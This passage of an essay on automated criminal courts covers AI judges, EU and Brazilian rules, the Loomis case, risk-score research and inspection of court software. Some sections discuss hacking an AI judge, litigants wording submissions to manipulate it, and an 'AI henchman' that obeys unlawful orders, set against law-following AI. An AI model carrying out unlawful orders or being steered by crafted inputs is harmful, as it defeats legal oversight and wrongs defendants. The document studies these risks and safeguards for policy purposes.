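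Ownership can also be mixed. The company iFlytek worked with Shanghai's courts, prosecutors and police to develop System 206, which helps the city's judges assess evidence in criminal cases. The prosecutors and police had a professional interest in convictions. Ferrari and colleagues name no defence lawyers among the system's creators, so no partner had a professional interest in acquittals.

The judiciary is probably the safest owner in a criminal case, because it is the only one of the three that is supposed to be impartial. But whoever owns the program, outsiders need a way to tell when it has changed. Each judgment could record which version produced it, and an independent inspection body could keep a copy of every version. If sentences got longer the day after an update, a defence lawyer could ask what had changed and who had approved it.

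### One system in place of many judges

Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, argue that automation centralises power whoever owns the software. Legal expertise is currently spread among many judges and lawyers, who mostly work separately and can check one another. Automation makes courts cheaper and more consistent by reducing the number of people involved, but this also removes those checks. Valvoda and colleagues call this an inherent problem that no technical advance will solve.

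England had 3,174 judicial posts by one count. A minister who wanted to slant judgments across the country would have to influence a large share of the people in those posts, and some of them would object or tell others. If a single program made the judgments, he might need help from only a few engineers.

They think the risk is much greater for judges than for lawyers. Competing law firms choose their own tools, and a client can leave a firm whose software works badly. But nearly all judges work for the state, which is likely to want one system so that everyone is treated the same. A defendant who dislikes a court's software can't take her case to another court. In common law countries judges also make law, so whoever controls the program would have some control over how the law develops.

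A defender of automation could reply that human judges aren't fully independent of one another either. A supreme court can change how every lower court decides a question, and most people regard that as a strength. But a supreme court hears both sides, publishes its reasons and puts its judges' names on the ruling, while a software update could affect as many cases without any of these safeguards. This suggests that an update should need something like a public hearing if it changes outcomes, but not if it only fixes a spelling mistake.

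### How Chinese courts monitor their judges

Software can also centralise control over human judges without replacing them. Ferrari and colleagues report that Chinese courts have had a strong reason to use it, because their caseload has grown about thirtyfold since 1978 while the number of judges has only tripled. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court ordered courts to publish their judgments online, and in 2015 the courts introduced the Same Type Case Reference system to make decisions more uniform. A judge uploads a complaint or a hearing record, and the software finds similar past cases. It can also suggest an outcome and calculate the expected sentence. Ferrari and colleagues write that the system is partly meant to strengthen supervision of ordinary judges and restrict their discretion.

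Chesterman describes software that issues an "abnormal judgment warning" when a judge's proposed outcome differs significantly from past data. Superiors used to review judgments for consistency, but this was impractical and undermined the authority of the judge who had heard the case. The software solves the practical problem, but it isn't clear that it does much to protect the judge's authority.

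FaXin, a national AI model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, apparently goes further. Ferrari and colleagues report that it alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and that a record of every action counts towards the judge's performance review. Their source is a forthcoming manuscript by Ernest Lim and Ilya Akdemir, so the claim needs some caution. They also cite work reporting that judges in some settings must explain in writing why they disagree with an AI ruling.

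These rules discourage judges from disagreeing with the system's recommendations. A judge with thirty cases waiting might think a recommended sentence is two months too long but accept it to avoid having to explain herself and getting a mark on her record. If enough judges do this, whoever controls the recommendations will control most of the sentences, even though a human signs every one.

The evidence that judges behave this way is much weaker than the evidence for the incentive. Ferrari and colleagues say it is unclear how many Chinese decisions involve AI. Studies of System 206 suggest that its benefits have been uneven and that judges use it mostly in simple, high-volume cases. Ferrari and colleagues also cite a claim that a "robojudge" in Hangzhou can decide some e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes itself, which would make it an automated judge in civil cases. They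 don't report how often it does so.

Alerts may reduce the effect of an individual judge's biases. But an unusual judgment is not necessarily wrong, and because the published record is incomplete, what looks normal depends partly on which judgments the courts have released. The alerts could also be used to check the software. If many judges began to disagree with it just after an update, that would be good evidence that the update was faulty. A court authority would learn this only if it treated disagreement as information about the software as well as about the judges.

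### Tampering and manipulated inputs

People other than the owner might also want to change a judgment. Volokh, who is otherwise optimistic about AI judges, considers hacking one of the most serious objections to them. Outsiders might break in and alter the program, or a dishonest designer might sell secret influence over it.

Human judges are open to similar corruption. Volokh cites a book reporting that in Chicago in the 1970s and 1980s, half the judges in the country's largest circuit court system could be bought or made to comply. Software has no family to threaten, but he thinks the danger may still be greater with AI judges, because one program might decide most of the cases in a jurisdiction, and corrupting it would be worth far more than bribing one person.

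A litigant might also exploit a fault without altering the program, by wording a submission so that the program gives weight to something irrelevant. Lawyers already play on human judges' sympathies. Volokh argues that we have a fair idea of how far this can sway a judge, but that a program might react strongly to a few particular words, and nobody knows how likely that is.

Letting anyone run the program would help with some of these problems and worsen others. A campaign group could test it for racial bias without the government's permission, but a rich litigant could also try thousands of versions of an argument and submit the one that works best. In criminal cases, the prosecution has the most to gain from this. If a ministry hosted the program and kept it secret, prosecutors might be able to rehearse their cases on it while defendants could not. A fair rule would either give both sides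 the same access or deny it to both.

Volokh expects that armed forces will have to solve similar security problems in their own AI systems, and that courts can then borrow the solutions. These may help against outsiders, if courts can afford them, but they would do little against an owner who is authorized to log in.

### Software that refuses unlawful orders

If software replaces officials who might have refused an unlawful order, its designers could try to make it refuse such orders too. This is the central proposal of O'Keefe and colleagues. They discuss AI agents, which are systems that can do computer-based tasks as a human would, and call them law-following if they are designed to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. They call an agent without this restriction an "AI henchman". An AI henchman running a prison would hold someone past his release date if the minister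 asked it to and was unlikely to get into trouble.

The idea borrows from the law on human employees and other agents. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, that law assumes that an agent has her own duty to obey the law, whatever the person she works for wants. O'Keefe and colleagues would place similar duties on the software and bar it from sensitive government work unless its developer could show that it obeyed them. Courts could set aside orders from a system without such safeguards. The government could also run its AI agents only on chips that block uncertified software.

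They do not claim that such a system would believe in the law. A computer may be unable to take Hart's internal point of view, as Knowlton argues, but a designer can still try to make a program behave like an official who does, and that behaviour is what matters to a prisoner whose sentence has ended.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer this to banning AI from government, because a ban would give up real benefits and officials may need AI to supervise other AI. They also expect AI agents to work from the ordinary text of the law, but language models have trouble choosing the right version of a statute, which is a reason for caution.

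Many legal rules are also hard to apply to AI systems because they depend on human concepts such as intent, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes. In the prison example, withholding medicine violates the US Constitution if officials are deliberately indifferent to a serious medical need, but it is hard to say what would count as indifference in a program.

The proposal is at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is not meant to present a consensus.

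#### Who decides what is lawful?

A system that refuses unlawful orders needs a way to identify them. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the system predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences on the ruling. Otherwise, the system could treat an action as lawful because it expected to bribe the judge or hide the evidence.

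Having the system predict how a court would rule works reasonably well for an automated prison warden under a human court, but it fails if the system is itself the court. An automated judge would be predicting its own output, so whatever it predicted would turn out to be correct. It could not rely on a higher court for the answer either if the same program decided the appeals.

Having a separate program carry out sentences and refuse unlawful ones doesn't solve the problem. If the warden program treats every judgment as lawful because a court issued it, it will imprison the thief for six years. If it checks each judgment against its own interpretation of the law, it becomes a second automated judge that can overrule the first, and nobody can overrule it.

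Human officials avoid this problem by refusing only in a narrow range of cases, and software could do the same. A warden program might check that a conviction exists, that the order names the right person and that the sentence is within the legal maximum. It would send any order that failed a check to a human judge. These checks would stop the six-year sentence but not a wrongful conviction, so they would replace the clerk's scrutiny of the papers much better than a police officer's doubts about the man at the door. The checks would also need a different owner from the automated judge, because otherwise an official who altered the sentences could alter the checks too.

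Someone must still settle disputes about what the checks should contain. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that a single judge's ruling could change the law for every government AI system, and suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear such disputes first. The country would need to have kept enough human judges to fill the panel.

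## Requiring a human judge to approve each decision

The simplest way to keep humans in charge of an automated judge is to give its output no legal force until a human judge adopts it. The large advantage over appeals is that this doesn't depend on the defendant noticing a mistake and complaining, so it covers everyone, including people who would have paid a wrongful fine just to end the matter. But the law is much clearer that a human should decide than it is about what she has to do before she signs.

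### The European Union's AI Act

Recital 61 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, states that AI tools can support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but imposes no duty of its own. The term "human-driven" is also vague enough to cover a judge who routinely approves an AI tool's decisions with little review.

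The binding duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Software that drafts the reasoning or outcome of a judgment is in this class, even if it handles only small claims, according to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. Software that merely transcribes hearings is not. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers to:

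- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system.

These requirements apply to the design of the software, so a provider can meet them with a program that judges can overrule, even if no judge ever reads a file. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires a person to approve each output.

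For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Act does require at least two people to separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this rule for police and border control. Article 14 has no such rule for court software, even when the software drafts a conviction.

None of these duties binds a court yet. A regulation that amended the Act in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the regulation's changes to the Act.

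### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The Law Enforcement Directive, an older European law, applies more directly to criminal justice because it governs how police, prosecutors and criminal courts use personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has an adverse legal effect on someone, "unless authorised by Union or Member State law". Any such law must contain safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

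Any national parliament can lift this ban. A parliament could probably authorise automatic convictions for fare dodging as long as convicted passengers could ask for a magistrate afterwards. The magistrate would then rehear cases on request rather than approve each conviction. The directive also bars data protection authorities from supervising courts "when acting in their judicial capacity". This protects human judges from interference by an outside agency, but with an automated judge it could prevent the specialists best able to examine the software from doing so.

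#### The SCHUFA judgment

The word "solely" seems to make the ban easy to evade. A ministry could have a program calculate every bail decision, pay someone to press a button, and claim that a human had decided.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU (2023), dealt with a similar problem in a case about loans. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sends it to banks. A woman asked SCHUFA to give her information about her score and to erase it. Her claim to the information was stronger if the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which also uses the phrase "based solely on automated processing". The other interpretation was that SCHUFA only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

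The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when the score plays "a determining role" in this way, producing it is itself the automated decision. It reasoned that the parties could otherwise get around the rule by treating the score as mere preparation. The applicant would also have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the agency would not owe her one and the bank generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

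The judgment concerns credit, and the CJEU has not had to decide whether it extends to criminal courts. But the Law Enforcement Directive uses the same wording, so the judgment's reasoning applies easily there too. If judges refused bail in almost every case where a program advised it, the program's advice would count as the decision, even though a judge signed the order. Like the bank, the judge would also be unable to tell the defendant how the developer had calculated his risk.

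However, a high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence. Judges who accept 98% of a program's outputs may be signing without reading, or they may be reading carefully and finding that the program is right 98% of the time. The only way to tell which is happening is to look at what the judges do with the wrong outputs.

### A right to a human judge

Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, submitted her report *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* to the General Assembly in July 2025. According to the press release on the report, reproduced by Scoop as *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use*, she believes the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge". She also wants the judiciary, not the government, to be responsible for adopting any technology that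 might affect judges' decisions.

Special rapporteurs are independent experts whose reports do not bind governments, but Satterthwaite's reading of the right to a fair trial has some academic support. *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, a journal article whose title means "the right to be judged by a human", argues that the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights implicitly require a human judge. It recommends making the requirement explicit, which would be wise because a government that wanted automated judges could point out that neither treaty's fair-trial article mentions humans.

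"Access to a human judge" might also require less than human approval of each decision. A defendant convicted by a program has access to a human judge if she can demand a rehearing before one, even if no human looked at the case until she asked.

### State v. Loomis

American courts have had to decide how much software may influence a judge who still makes the decision herself. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis's sentencing judge had seen his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision, and risk assessments suggesting that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

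Loomis argued that the scores had denied him due process in three ways: he could not check their accuracy because the method was a trade secret, his sentence was not individualized because the scores described groups of offenders, and the scores took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments, noting that he could verify the answers about his criminal history, that the judge had also weighed other factors, and that a tool ignoring sex would misclassify both men and women.

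But the court limited what judges could do with the scores. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, for example when deciding whether a low-risk offender can safely stay out of prison, but the score may not determine the sentence. Any report that contains one must also warn the judge about its weaknesses:

- The developer has not disclosed how the program weighs its factors.
- Nobody had yet checked the program against Wisconsin's own population.
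- Some studies raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Somebody has to keep monitoring and adjusting it as the population changes.

Two judges in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, and insisted that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges who consider such a tool to set out "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record.

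The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that judges could follow the ruling. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, he points out that, other things being equal, a high score will make an offender much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison. His objection can be taken further. There is little reason to include a score in the report unless it can affect the sentence, and a score that carries any weight will determine the sentence in some borderline case.

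An appeal court can hardly tell which cases those are. Loomis's sentence was upheld partly because the judge had named other factors that could support it, and a judge can nearly always do that. The court authority would learn more from overall figures, such as how sentences differ for similar offenders on either side of the line between "medium" and "high" risk.

### What judges do with a risk score

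Laws that require human involvement usually treat automation bias as the main danger, but evidence from American courts suggests that judges ignore the machine fairly often. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole decisions and found that the scores have had modest effects at most.

The best single study is the first randomised trial of such a tool in real courts. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates defendants awaiting trial on nine factors, in 1,891 cases. The judge received the PSA's recommendation in one group of cases but not in the control group. Judges who received it followed it about 70% of the time. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how often judges were too lenient with people who went on to offend or too strict with people who did not. This held for men and women and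 across racial groups.

Many cases are easy, and a judge who had never seen the PSA's recommendation would often have made the same choice, so the 70% doesn't measure how often the PSA changed a decision. The recommendations had no effect on errors, which suggests that they seldom changed a judge's mind, or that the changes caused as many errors as they prevented.

An analysis of the same trial compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges working alone. Always following the PSA in this court would have led to more mistakes than the judges made, in particular by imposing cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

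#### When overrides make things worse

In other courts, judges might have made better decisions by following a program's advice. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose study the review describes, trained a machine-learning program on past bail cases and simulated its decisions. They estimated that it could have reduced crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people. The judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, and so released high-risk people accused of something minor. These gains are simulated, and judges might have ignored the program's advice.

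Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) compared the score's recommendations with the sentences judges passed. Judges often departed from the score, and the offender's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the score recommended, but black offenders tended to get longer ones. Judges may have had good reasons for some of these departures, because the score measured none of what they saw in the courtroom. Still, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the racial pattern may reflect judges' bias against people from another group. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that systematically following the score's recommendations would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending.

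Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 bail judges whose cases had been assigned at random, which made the judges' results comparable. Some of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. They paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges that the algorithm had not taken into account. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups were equally free to depart from the advice and had the same kind of extra information, but only the first group knew which parts of it mattered. A rule that simply encourages judges to disagree with the algorithm would therefore help in some courtrooms and do harm in others.

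#### From scores to finished decisions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias. In Virginia, the risk score's influence even declined over time. Their conclusion seems fair for risk scores in American courts, although they caution that good studies cover only a few tools and places.

Findings from studies of risk scores do not transfer easily to an automated judge whose decisions need human approval. A bail judge with a risk score still has to decide for herself, and the score is one piece of information in the file. A judge who approves finished decisions can accept each one with a click, but to reject one she has to do the work herself. Most of the tools in these studies are also simple point systems. A language model could give her four pages of confident reasoning that cites the right statute,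 and she would probably find that much harder to disagree with than a number.

Judges also took shortcuts long before they had software. The review mentions a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail, but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a simple two-factor rule best described how about three-quarters of the participants decided. English magistrates, with no machine recommending conviction, signed thousands of rail-fare convictions that were later annulled, without noticing that the train companies had no power to bring the cases that way. They had a large pile of similar files and no reason to suspect that all of them shared a fault.

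### Who gets the blame

Human approval also changes who is accountable for mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Humans, Law and Technology Interactions* (Contini, 2020) compares AI with the ordinary software courts have used for decades, such as online forms and filing systems. Ordinary software does a fixed set of things, so lawyers can check it against the law, and its developers and owners remain accountable for how it works. With AI, Contini argues, accountability passes to the user. A judge remains responsible for decisions she makes on an AI system's advice, even though she cannot see how the system works.

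Suppose a language model drafts a sentencing order under a version of the statute that did not apply when the defendant committed the offence. The judge, who has forty other drafts to read, signs it. When the mistake is discovered, the developer can cite a contract that calls its product a drafting aid that a judge must check. The ministry can say that a judge made the decision, as the law requires. The judge can say that she had only three minutes to review the draft. She is probably immune from a claim for damages, if courts follow the reasoning in *Phillips v. Parlade*, but her name is on the order, and she is the one newspapers and disciplinary bodies will question.

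So the judge could take most of the blame for the software, even though she has the least influence over it. This is unfair to her and, more practically, it won't fix anything, because she can't retrain the model and didn't decide how many drafts she had to read in a day. A developer who expects the judge to take the blame also has less reason to look for faults before selling the system.

There is still a case for keeping the judge responsible, because she would have little reason to read the drafts if she could always blame the software. A legislature could divide responsibility by the kind of fault. The judge would be responsible for mistakes that a competent reader should have found in the time available, such as a sentence above the legal maximum. The developer or deployer would be responsible for the rest and could not use the judge's signature as a defence. To apply this rule, a court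 would need to know what was on the judge's screen and for how long. These records could easily be used to supervise judges, as they have been in China, so the judiciary would have to control them.

### What real approval requires

A judge's approval is useful only if she would refuse a wrong decision. To do that, she needs the original file and a way to ask the defendant questions, as well as the draft. Contini describes how court software accepts only the inputs its designers planned for. England's online service for money claims, for instance, limits how many characters people can use to describe their case. A judge who reads only the software's summary will miss whatever the form left out.

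The judge also needs the legal skill to decide the case herself and some knowledge of how this particular program tends to go wrong, because people expect human mistakes and software makes different ones. A program might apply the wrong year's statute to a whole class of cases while writing an otherwise flawless opinion in each, which a human judge rarely does. Article 14 of the AI Act provides for knowledge of the program by requiring systems to be understandable to their overseers. Legal skill may be harder to maintain, because judges learn to sentence by sentencing, and someone who has spent ten years approving drafts may no longer trust her own view of what sentence a theft deserves.

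The law can easily give a judge the right to reject any automated output, but her workload also affects whether she can use that right. A judge with 100 files to review in a five-hour day has three minutes for each. If deciding a case from scratch takes 15 minutes, each rejection adds 12 minutes to her day, and ten add two hours. If the court authority counts only completed files, she will look slow. It could avoid this by passing rejected cases to another judge or by giving her credit for the time they take.

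Abrahamson's requirement that judges give reasons on the record would help an appeal court see what the judge had considered. Requiring reasons only when judges disagree with the program, as some Chinese courts reportedly do, makes it easier to agree. Requiring them only when judges agree would encourage disagreement, and might produce poor overrides like those some American bail judges made. Requiring a short reason in every case is fairer, but the reason is easy to fake, since a program that can draft the judgment can also draft the judge's reason for approving it. A brief reason that refers to something specific in the file would be more useful than a long statement of general agreement.

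#### Deciding before looking

A stronger safeguard is to have the judge reach her own decision before she sees the software's. The software's decision then can't influence hers, and any difference between them is a sign that one needs another look. The European Commission's examples reflect a similar idea. The Commission treats software that writes the draft judgment as high-risk, but is less strict about software that checks a judge's own finished draft against the file and points out factual questions she has missed.

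A judge who decides every case before seeing the program's output saves no time, so courts might use this method for all prison sentences and a random sample of fines. The sample would show how often judges and software disagree when neither has influenced the other. If independent judges disagree with the program in 8% of cases, and judges who see its output first reject only 1%, the difference suggests that the second group is approving most of the decisions they would have disagreed with on their own.

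A court authority could also test its judges' attention by mixing a few files with deliberate errors into the day's work. If judges caught nine out of ten of these errors, the public would have some reason to trust their approvals. The authority would have to use invented defendants, so that no missed error could send anyone to prison, and it would be sensible to publish results for the whole court rather than for each judge. Judges might resent the tests, but without some check of this kind, nobody will know whether approval works until there is a scandal.

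### The time budget

All of this takes time, which is what automation is supposed to save. The total is simple to calculate:

hours needed = number of cases × minutes per case ÷ 60

The table applies this to 100,000 cases a year and assumes that a judge can spend 1,000 hours a year on approvals.

| Time per case | Hours for 100,000 cases | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 1,250 | 1.25 |
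| 3 minutes | 5,000 | 5 |
| 15 minutes | 25,000 | 25 |

In 45 seconds, a judge can read a name, an offence and a penalty, and would catch a six-year sentence for an offence with a six-month maximum. In 15 minutes, she could read a short file and form her own view, although a contested case with witnesses would need far longer.

The middle row is close to what already happens in England's single justice procedure. Gibbs's figure of up to a hundred cases a day works out at about three minutes each over five hours. At that rate, the 780,383 cases brought in 2024 would take about 7,800 sitting days. Spending 15 minutes on each of these minor cases would take about 39,000 days, or five times as much of magistrates' time, not counting any time saved by software.

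#### What the time buys

Longer reviews should correct more errors, but approving judges, like appeal courts, can also introduce new ones. As in the formula for appeals, *N* is the number of decisions and *e* the share that are wrong. The judge corrects a share *d* of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes a share *f* of the right ones. Then:

errors left = N × e × (1 − d) + N × (1 − e) × f

Suppose an automated judge makes 100,000 decisions and 2% of them are wrong. If a human judge's 45-second glance at each decision corrects a tenth of the errors and introduces no new ones, 1,800 of the 2,000 errors remain. Suppose a 15-minute review corrects 80% of the errors, leaving 400, but the human judges also make 1% of the 98,000 correct decisions wrong. That adds 980 errors, for a total of 1,380, which is still better than the glance. If they made 2% of the correct decisions wrong instead, the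 total would be 2,360, and defendants as a group would be better off without the review.

The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured *d* or *f* for judges who approve finished criminal decisions. Research on bail and sentencing scores gives good reason to think that *f* is not zero and varies widely between judges. Some of the new errors would be acts of mercy, which many people would not count as errors.

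More accurate software makes careful approval harder to sustain. In the example, the 15-minute reviews take 25,000 hours and correct 1,600 errors, or about 16 hours of a judge's time for each one. If the developer reduced the error rate from 2% to 0.2%, each correction would take about 156 hours. A judge could work for a month without finding an error, and would find it difficult to read the next file as though it might contain one. The ministry would see that it had paid a month's salary for no corrections, and would be tempted to cut the review to 45 seconds. Yet a new statute or a faulty update could suddenly raise the error rate again, after judges had got used to signing routinely.

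## Licensing and inspecting automated judges

A judge who approves decisions one at a time is unlikely to notice a fault that affects one file in 500. An inspection body could look for such faults by running the program on thousands of files before any court relied on it. It could refuse to license the program if the results were poor.

The European Union and Brazil have rules that cover part of licensing and inspection, but they wrote them for software that helps human judges. Knowing what a full inspection would involve makes the gaps in those rules easier to see.

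### What an inspection body would do

#### Limiting the program's work

A licence should specify which cases the program may decide. For example, it might cover guilty pleas to fare dodging by adults and exclude any case where the defendant disputes a fact. A narrow licence makes testing easier because there are fewer kinds of case to test. It also prevents a court from gradually giving the program work that nobody has tested it on.

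The program then has to identify the cases it is not allowed to decide and pass them to a human judge, which can be harder than deciding the rest. A passenger who pleads guilty but adds that the ticket machine was broken may have a defence, but a program that reads only the tick-box will convict her.

#### Testing before release

Testing a program on past cases shows how it handles the usual mix of files. The inspectors should keep these files from the developer, because a program trained on them could reproduce the right answers without being able to decide new cases. Judges make mistakes, so the original judgments are not reliable enough to test against. The inspectors could instead ask three judges to decide each file again without seeing the original result. If all three agree, the program should reach the same result. If they differ, the law probably leaves room for more than one answer,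 and the inspectors should not count any of the judges' answers as an error.

Inspectors can test the effect of a single fact by constructing pairs of case files that differ only in that fact. Changing the defendant's name should not change the outcome, but adding a previous conviction may well change the sentence. Some of the constructed cases should depend on recent changes in the law, where language models have done badly.

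The number of files matters too. If a program is wrong in a share *e* of cases, its chance of getting *n* randomly chosen files all right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives a useful approximation:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

A program that gets 300 files right could still be wrong in 1% of cases, or 1,000 out of 100,000. After 3,000 correct files, that possible error rate falls to 0.1%, or 100 out of 100,000. A developer who claimed one error in a million would need a perfect run of three million files to prove it, and no panel of judges could prepare that many.

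The legislature should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because a ministry that has already paid for a program will be tempted to find its score acceptable. The mark should be stricter for prison sentences than for fines, and it should allow fewer wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals.

#### Approving new versions

Every new version of an automated judge needs its own approval, because a change meant for one kind of case can affect others. Washington State's corrections department reprogrammed its software to comply with a court ruling and began releasing some prisoners too early.

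The inspectors can run the old and new versions on the same 20,000 files and read every file whose outcome changes. Suppose the update is meant to excuse passengers whose phones ran out of battery. If 300 outcomes change and 280 of those files mention a phone, the inspectors should find out what happened in the other 20. A language model may give different answers to the same file, so they should also run the old version twice to see how many outcomes change by chance.

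Inspectors must then make sure that courts use the version they approved. A court can check its copy by comparing its hash, a short code computed from the program's files, with the hash of the approved version. The hash will change if anyone alters the files. This check doesn't work if the court sends its cases to a model on the developer's servers, unless the licence lets inspectors check those servers. Urgent repairs could have a shorter test, provided that human judges decide the affected cases until the new version passes.

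#### Checking live decisions

After release, the inspectors should draw a random sample of the program's decisions and give the files to human judges, who decide them without knowing the program's answer. For a sample of *n* files with a disagreement rate *p*, the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If judges disagree with the program in 5% of 1,000 sampled files, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. At 15 minutes a file, the sample takes 250 hours of judges' time, compared with 25,000 hours to review all 100,000 decisions that carefully. This time saving is the main advantage of inspection over human approval. But nobody checks the other 99,000 decisions, so most of the people the program has wronged will get no help unless the inspectors find a fault that their cases share.

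Human judges disagree with each other, so a disagreement between a judge and the program doesn't by itself show that the program made an error. The inspectors could give the same few hundred files to two judges. If the judges disagree with each other in 6% of files and with the program in 7%, the program's rate of disagreement is close to normal for a judge. If the judges disagree with each other in only 1% of files but still disagree with the program in 7%, the program probably has a fault. The inspectors should also take extra files from small but important groups, such as people sentenced to prison, since a random sample may contain very few of them.

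#### Publishing the results

The inspection body should publish error rates for each version of the program, type of case and group of defendants, and describe what each update changed. A defence lawyer could then show that her client's case belongs to a group in which the program often goes wrong. Publication would also make it harder for the inspectors to overlook a fault as a favour to the ministry. The test files should stay secret, or the next developer will train its program on them.

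### The European Union's high-risk rules

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, and its point 8 covers AI that helps a court to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that developers of high-risk systems must have a quality management system and look for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights.

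The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents to a national authority. They must report an incident as soon as they establish that their system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. If a program unlawfully kept people in prison, that would probably count as serious. In Washington, officials knew about the early releases for three years before the governor announced them, so a 15-day limit could make a great difference.

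However, under the Act the developer of court software assesses its own compliance before release and needs no licence or outside testing. In some circumstances, a developer can even decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. It must then document that assessment, which the authorities can ask to see, and register the system. A developer could hardly make this claim about an automated judge, but might make it about a tool that sorts cases for the judge.

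The Act may not apply to the simplest automated judges. Its definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and a program that turns a guilty plea into a fixed fine does not infer anything. A European country could therefore copy England's automatic conviction scheme without having to follow the high-risk rules, although the people it convicted would need an inspector about as much as people judged by AI.

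These duties will not apply to court software until December 2027. According to the amending regulation, they were postponed because technical standards were late and the national bodies that oversee and assess compliance were set up late, which together made the rules more burdensome than expected. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. A country planning to license automated judges should expect similar delays, because writing a test that defines a good sentence for theft will probably take longer than passing a law that requires the test.

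### Brazil's rules for its own courts

In Brazil, the judiciary regulates its own AI. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which supervises every court except the Supreme Court, set out the rules in its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). According to Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom helped to draft the resolution, judges had already begun using ChatGPT and Claude for tasks such as summarising documents. They had a strong incentive, since the average Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year.

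Brazil's resolution bans systems whose results a human can't review, and it forbids judges to use language models as autonomous decision-makers. Brazil does not allow automated judges, so it has no licence for them. The resolution also bans software that assesses people's personality or behaviour to predict reoffending, if a judge would use the prediction to justify a decision. That appears to rule out scores like the one in the Loomis case.

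Other uses are either high-risk or low-risk. The high-risk list, printed with the CNJ's *Resolução nº 616, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), includes software that profiles people's behaviour and software that weighs evidence. A court that wants to use a high-risk system has to:

- document in plain language how it works, and update the document when the system changes
- keep automatic logs of its operation, where technically possible
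- take measures against discriminatory results
- assess its effects on fundamental rights and publish the conclusions on Sinapses, the courts' national AI platform.

A national committee oversees all this. It can move a system into a higher risk class, order an audit and set the standard method for audits, and it must publish a yearly report. This makes it much closer to an inspection body than anything the AI Act requires for courts. Under the 2025 text, the committee had 14 full members. Members from the courts, the judges' associations and the council could vote, while representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society could speak but not vote. The CNJ (2026) has since amended the membership rule, which no longer begins with a fixed number.

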